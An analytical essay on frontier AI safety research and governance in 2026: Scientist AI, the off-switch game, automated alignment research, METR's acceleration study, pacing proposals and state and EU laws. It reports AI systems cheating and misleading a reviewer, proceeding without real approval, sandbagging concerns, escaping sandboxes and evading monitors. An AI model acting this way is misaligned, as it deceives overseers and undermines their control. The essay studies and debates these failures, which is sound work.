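Bengio would rather build a system without goals, because goals could go wrong. His proposed "Scientist AI" would generate explanations for what it observes, keep several when the evidence fits more than one, and answer questions with probabilities. It would treat a sentence in its training data as something somebody wrote, which might be false.

Such a system could also screen the actions of ordinary agents. Before each action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it breaks a safety rule, on any plausible reading of the rule, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to be very strict. With a limit of 0.1%, an agent that took 1,000 independent actions, each with exactly that probability of breaking a rule, would have about a 63% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). So the estimates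 would have to be accurate for very rare events, where there is little data to check them against.

A user could also turn the predictor into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal, then carrying out the answers. The design addresses goals that the system might develop but does little about its owner's goals. MIRI believes that solving long problems is the same as pursuing a goal. If so, a very capable Scientist AI couldn't remain free of goals.

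The Singapore Consensus presents the Scientist AI as a possible design that might one day come with mathematical limits on its errors. Its inclusion is weak evidence that it will work, because Bengio helped steer the document and his non-profit, LawZero, is developing the design.

### Russell's off-switch

Russell would still build agents that act, but he would make them uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask. Researchers call this an assistance game. The machine's only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn.

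Suppose a household robot is considering booking its owner a non-refundable holiday. It estimates that the booking is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it books at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get by doing nothing. Now suppose it proposes the holiday first, and the owner, who knows whether they want it, can veto it or switch the robot off. A good holiday is still worth +10, but the owner would stop a bad one, leaving 0, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off-switch alone. This depends on the robot being unsure, because a robot that was certain the owner would love the holiday would gain nothing by asking.

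Asking is worth less when the owner makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the holiday is good or bad, asking is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. Asking is then worse than doing nothing if the owner is wrong more than about 43% of the time. The threshold is lower when the robot is more confident, as in the second row of the table, where the robot is 90% sure the holiday is good.

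| Chance the holiday is good | Books at once | Asks an owner who never errs | Asks an owner who errs 20% of the time | Asks an owner who errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | +3.2 | −1 |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | +6.8 | +3.5 |

The confident robot expects to do better by ignoring its owner once it thinks the owner errs more than about 18% of the time, even if it is wrong about that. It could also keep asking but describe the holiday in a way that gets a yes. An engineer could add a rule that the robot must always obey a veto, but then safety would come from the rule, and Russell's idea was attractive because the machine would want to obey.

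Bengio and colleagues mention the more basic difficulty that people's preferences are often incomplete and change under influence, possibly including the machine's. Nobody built today's language models as assistance games, so their behaviour doesn't test Russell's theory, but it does show how asking permission can go wrong in practice. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user before taking certain actions, but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after getting only automated replies, in some cases after recognising that the replies were automated.

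### Getting AI to do the research

All this work takes researchers' time, and AI companies hope that AI can do more of it. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten known faults out of other models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes).

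Five copies of Claude worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model, and shared its score with the others. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. Chen and colleagues didn't show the copies the test questions or tell them about another benchmark held back for a final check. A method also didn't count if it damaged the model's general abilities or used answers copied from a stronger model.

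Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. For all ten faults, Claude's top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people needs more care. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans tackled. But Claude tried roughly 150 methods per fault and saw the scores, while the humans submitted an idea and couldn't revise it. Because the scores are slightly random, picking the best of 150 also overstates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and don't treat the comparison as direct. Anthropic's summary has a more quotable contrast, that Claude closed 85% of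 the gap on deception while humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually Claude Opus 4.8 resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plans. The reviewer and the monitor that confirmed the cheating were also copies of Opus 4.8. Bengio and colleagues worry about this kind of arrangement because nobody has verified that the overseeing AI is trustworthy.

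In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is encouraging if you hope each generation of AI can help align the next, but both figures come from an automated audit of the same ten faults.

The study's main limitation is that Claude had a score to improve, while the faults that might lead to loss of control could be rare or new, with no benchmark to measure them. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through much more reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study has a bolder title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" describes the result better than "reliably".

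An AI might also do safety research badly on purpose. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like. AISI found no sabotage when it tested Astra on simulated safety research. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test doesn't fully resolve Williams's concern because Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to.

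### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions. For a hacking evaluation, the main claim might be that the test won't harm outsiders. The smaller claims might be that the agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor will detect it if they do, and that staff will then stop them.

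Writing down a safety case makes it easier to see what would prove it wrong. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May had evidence against the first of those claims. If there had been a written safety case, someone might have realised that the whole argument needed to be reviewed.

The arithmetic in a safety case deserves suspicion. If agents have a 10% chance of escaping and the monitor misses 10% of escapes, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1%. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of such a model's escapes, the chance is 5%.

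Readers can examine OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra in the same way. The company concedes that monitoring has become weaker but says Astra is better aligned. Much of the evidence for better alignment comes from tests that Astra may have recognised as tests, or from reasoning that reveals less. One of the stronger results depends only on what the models did. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. At maximum effort, Sol made a serious attempt at the forbidden route 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, because the test involved only two planted services.

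### What more research won't settle

The Singapore Consensus sets out a long list of priorities that its contributors agreed on. For loss of control, it calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, written reasoning that stays honest and readable, ways to verify AI overseers, and secure access for outside assessors. For open-weight models, it calls for better ways to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because users can strip out most other safeguards. This year it also has a separate section on society's ability to cope with failures, since prevention keeps falling short. That section includes faster software repairs, screening of DNA orders, and shared incident reports.

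They did not agree on how to rank these, so a funder who can afford only one won't learn from them which to choose. They left policy out of scope. They were blunt about the limits of their own work, saying that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's incidents, and that market incentives weren't enough to make companies do it.

Research also can't settle how much risk is acceptable, or who gets to decide. Even if an engineer showed that an agent had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, people could reasonably disagree about whether to release it. Unlike Russell's robot, which has one owner, a frontier model has millions of users and affects people who never chose to use it.

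Companies also have to adopt the methods. Astra uses a more efficient design, the looped Transformer, that worried several safety experts. Fortune (2026) reports that they mainly feared other companies might copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable, because even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might". A company that kept to such a standard alone could end up with a slower or more expensive model than its rivals, so each company has a reason to wait unless the others agree to it too or a law requires the testing.

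## Judging proposals to slow the leading companies

In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, and then their chief executives, proposed ways for the companies to slow down together without stopping. Most of them call this "pacing", but they don't all ask for the same thing.

### From an employees' letter to a draft law

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause some of their research whenever a model fails. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work too. Everyone would resume once adequate precautions were in place.

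In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes the letter as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary. Someone could therefore sign it while believing the right time to slow down was years away. It's still striking that so many signed, since a slowdown could be expensive for their employers.

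Amodei took up the phrase in September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. AI's growing part in its own development and the Hugging Face attack have since changed his mind. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

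Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to include authoritarian governments. A company can take the first step alone. The second is legally awkward because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some of it would need government support. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't commit him to any policy.

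### What Amodei wants Congress to require

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents as a minimum. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, happens to contain one of the more detailed summaries:

1. Risk assessment. A company must assess the risks before it trains a frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
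2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or testers they license, check for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
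5. Pacing the frontier. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass one without adequate safety and security, even if they pose no imminent danger.

The rules on training and internal use would close a gap. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so a law that applied only to releases wouldn't have covered it.

Someone outside the company also has to read the risk assessments critically. METR (2026) reviewed a report that Anthropic published in February and found that the evidence in it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic's own staff could have noticed these problems, but they had less reason to look for them.

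Embedded evaluators are supposed to make it possible to check all the other promises. They would watch how a company trains its models, see whether it follows its own safety rules, and report incidents. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. But an evaluator invited by a company has less power than a bank supervisor, who is backed by a public authority. Even with that backing, the Federal Reserve's supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank without making it fix them quickly, according to the Fed's review of the bank's 2023 collapse.

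In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says the evaluators aren't yet getting the full "employee-like access" promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The fifth principle depends heavily on the agency. According to Hot Air, Amodei has in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI safety body at NIST, the US standards institute. In June, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired the center's new head within days of hiring him. Its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of that spring's crisis over new models. Ball also complained that the government was already holding back releases without deciding what a company must do to get permission. An agency in that position will tend to refuse everything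 or, under enough pressure, approve everything.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that a better agency would solve this. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do in future, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). Test evidence partly supports them, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. But an agency could require strong security and outside monitoring without being able to predict exactly what a model will do.

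### OpenAI's limit without a number

Altman and Brockman published "People must remain in control of the future" hours after Amodei's second essay. They want a limit on superintelligence that could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. This argument goes further than Amodei, who writes mainly about speed.

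To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For each fragment of a passage, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and then calculates:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the correct fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity.

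Perplexity has advantages as a common yardstick, because it takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on how well a tester prompts the model. But companies would have to use the same text, which none of their models had seen in training, and adjust for differences in how their models split text into fragments. A bigger problem is that reinforcement learning can make an agent much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by using tools and working together, and a perplexity score would be a poor measure of either ability.

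Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI has already said that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but Altman and Brockman don't say whether Astra would pass. Constantin notes that they also don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

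Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, so it at least has named participants. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It appears in the table beside the executives' proposals.

| Proposal | Who must act | What sets off the duty | Who checks | What follows a breach |
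|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Companies, then governments | No fixed trigger | Embedded evaluators | Bad publicity, unless governments pass a law |
| Amodei, November | Companies at or near the frontier | Training, internal use or a capability threshold | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block the model |
| Altman and Brockman | Frontier companies, under shared standards | Capability thresholds, with no number yet | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
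| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Having signed | Outside auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Much of the case for slowing down depends on the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. METR investigated this claim at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to data on unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November.

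METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate is also about double, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

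METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run to finish.

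The finding has other weaknesses. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. On the other hand, the estimate could understate future progress if AI takes over more kinds of research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

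Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admits that the company "redacted a lot". In his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR. METR takes donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

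The access still gave the public new information. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic later estimated it at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that only the company's staff could use. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). McCandlish says this study is separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei promised. The study shows why those evaluators' contracts matter, since even an evaluator with full access can't do much to inform the public if the company decides what they may publish.

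### How much time a waiting period buys

One way to judge Amodei's waiting period is to compare it with how fast models improve. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, it added that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, though it had only six data points for this. The table shows each wait as a share of one doubling time.

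| Doubling time | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15% | 66% | 99% |
| 4 months | 11% | 49% | 74% |
| 5 months | 9% | 39% | 59% |
| 7 months | 7% | 28% | 42% |

If time horizons double every four months, Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about 11% of a doubling period, and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law are about half to three quarters of one. These figures are only a rough guide. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, not how dangerous the model is or how much it helps with research. The trend may also have changed since METR measured it.

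The larger problem is that the company's staff continue their research during the wait, with help from the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research go twice as fast as it would without AI, and the new one makes it go 2.2 times as fast. Over 60 days, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 132. With the new model, it could do the missing 12 days' worth in about five and a half days, so in this example a 60-day wait sets research back by less than a week.

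But if the new model made research go ten times as fast, the same wait would set it back by 48 days. The rule therefore has little effect when a new model is a modest improvement and a large effect when it is a major one, which suits the rule's purpose. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

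A long wait would also matter more if new models came often. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If each was a significant advance, a 90-day wait would often have left the company using a helper at least one generation behind its best. With a 14-day wait, it would have caught up quickly each time.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14 days are close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes it will take six more generations of Claude to produce a system that Anthropic can't stop. Six 14-day waits would delay that system by 84 days, less than three months. He thinks even six generations may be a gross overestimate.

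By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could make a large difference. So the objection is strong against what Anthropic has promised and weaker against what Amodei wants Congress to pass. It is still serious, because if only two generations remain, a 90-day wait for each would delay progress by only six months, and both calculations rest on the generous assumption that all progress stops during the waits. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, also thinks the longer waits are too short, and says nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

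The second purpose of a wait is to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Even 14 days is useful, since Apollo had only three days to test Astra. The waiting period would need tight drafting, though, because a company could release many small improvements and claim that none was "significantly" more capable. Anthropic also lets its safety researchers use a new model immediately, and a better way to train a model to behave can easily be a better way to train it to do other things.

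Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in front can still do this to some extent, so the argument supports staying in the business more than it supports staying ahead. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he'd support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined.

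### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment. Altman and Brockman say the pause had "a real competitive cost" and that they could not tell whether other companies were working to comparable standards.

Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November to January, and says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei says the company will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if all work at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, a year at METR's figure of 1.9 times the old pace would still have produced about 1.7 times the old amount of progress (1.9 × 46/52).

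Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main research teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. That may matter more than the six-week delay, because it changes what people work on after the delay ends. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

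Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). A critic quoted by Hot Air suspects that Anthropic missed its training schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't rule that out, but an embedded evaluator with access to the schedule could.

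Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call in September, The Indian Express reports. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are consistent with pacing, which never meant stopping them, but they show how little a company gives up by agreeing with the idea.

The best reason to doubt voluntary promises is that Anthropic dropped one of its own. It used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that promise for cases where it doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The promise is now weakest in a close race, when people would most need it. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only Anthropic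 would make that judgment.

Spending commitments also make it harder for a company to stop. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from before Anthropic's listing, says the company had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and couldn't cancel about 80% of it. It would therefore owe more than $400 billion whether or not it used the computers. Amodei may be sincere, but future managers will have to make the same payments.

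### Who gains from the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would let the biggest companies write the rules and then keep others out, because start-ups can't afford as many lawyers. He also complains that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Whether that's true depends on how the legislation defines "frontier". Hot Air quotes an unnamed critic who says that draft legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The critic estimates that today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. If the critic is right, the draft would also cover many models well below the frontier.

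Better drafting could keep AI rules from favouring incumbents over start-ups. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and no start-up meets both tests. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* raises the subtler worry that if only a few organisations qualify to assess models, their waiting lists could shut companies out without any official refusing them.

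Hot Air also argues that the likely assessors are too close to Anthropic because they share its funders and friends. These ties are real, and they're a good reason to include some assessors who don't have them. But the ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic's February report or from saying that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

Critics on the left fear weak rules more than burdensome ones. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, June 2025) warned that companies might support a mild federal law to block stricter state ones. It cited Washington state's law on facial recognition, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, although many campaigners wanted a ban on police use. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei now says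 that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic's lobbying has conflicted with it. According to Bullock, the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger, a restriction that Amodei's fifth principle rejects. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles a top priority, but Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills. He suggests testing this by writing the law that Amodei describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports it.

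## Judging proposals for national law

Unlike the voluntary plans, a law can bind a company that doesn't want to cooperate. Amodei's outline for Congress is one of many proposals, and several states and the European Union already have laws for frontier models. Most of these laws require companies to disclose information, but few let an official stop a release.

### Safety plans and incident reports

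California's SB 53 was the first American state law on frontier AI. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, requires such a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours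 if someone is in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

The company decides what goes into its framework, so it could write an undemanding one and follow it. If it removes a promise, as Anthropic did from its safety policy in February, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. The framework is still more binding than a voluntary promise, because the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks it.

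Companies probably don't have to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from loss of control. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI's agents did that.

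An earlier version of the bill was tougher. Another analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.002% for one earning $50 billion.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version closely follows California's law, but a company gets only 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. *New York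 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. That power could matter more than the larger fine, since the office could add reporting duties without a new law.

A deadline might have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach sooner. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August but reported it only on 10 September. New York's 72-hour deadline would have run out on about 15 August, and California's 15-day deadline on about 27 August. But the breach probably wouldn't have met either state's definition of an incident, and neither law requires the company to tell the victim, only a state office.

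Opponents of state laws complain that they create a patchwork of different rules. This complaint is weaker for frontier models than for chatbots and pricing software, where many more businesses have to follow each state's rules. The New York and California laws on frontier models require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. After Illinois passed a similar law in July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the three laws "essentially a national framework". Their deadlines differ, but a company can handle this by always meeting the shortest one.

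### Audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, which they must do every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and describes each failure. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. Skipping the audit can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The agency can charge developers for running the scheme, so the scheme won't depend entirely on the state budget.

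California and New York both considered annual audits and dropped them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the California bill required audits from 2030. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the same requirement in New York's law before the amendment.

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could get an excellent report. The company will also choose and pay its auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts.

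In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. It also bars them from checking their own earlier work or having a financial interest that could impair their judgment. SB 813 creates a higher, optional grade for auditors who prove their expertise to the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

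Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Developers' incentive to get one is some protection in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear. A registered auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration.

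The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own audit regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the state to accept similar audits that a company has already had for other purposes. OpenAI supported the laws. It may well believe in them, but they were also easy to support because they don't oblige it to do anything.

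Nine days after signing, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to speed up both schemes. He also asked for expert advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies, a government-verified "kill switch", and making companies report loss-of-control events. The last request suggests he had noticed the gap in SB 53.

An audit law may not work by itself, as New York City's rule on hiring software shows. Since July 2023, employers using certain automated tools have had to publish an independent bias audit every year. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found 18 published audits. The rule covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the rule or exempt. The frontier laws are easier to police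 because they apply to a handful of large companies and use thresholds that are less open to dispute.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act gives a public authority much more power. Since August 2025, companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market have had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk.

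A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in its own way that it meets them.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

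Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use these powers well. It needs staff who understand frontier models, and it competes for them with companies that pay far more. The Act also doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so it probably didn't cover OpenAI's internal model in the Hugging Face attack. California's law partly fills this gap.

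| Law | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | State emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
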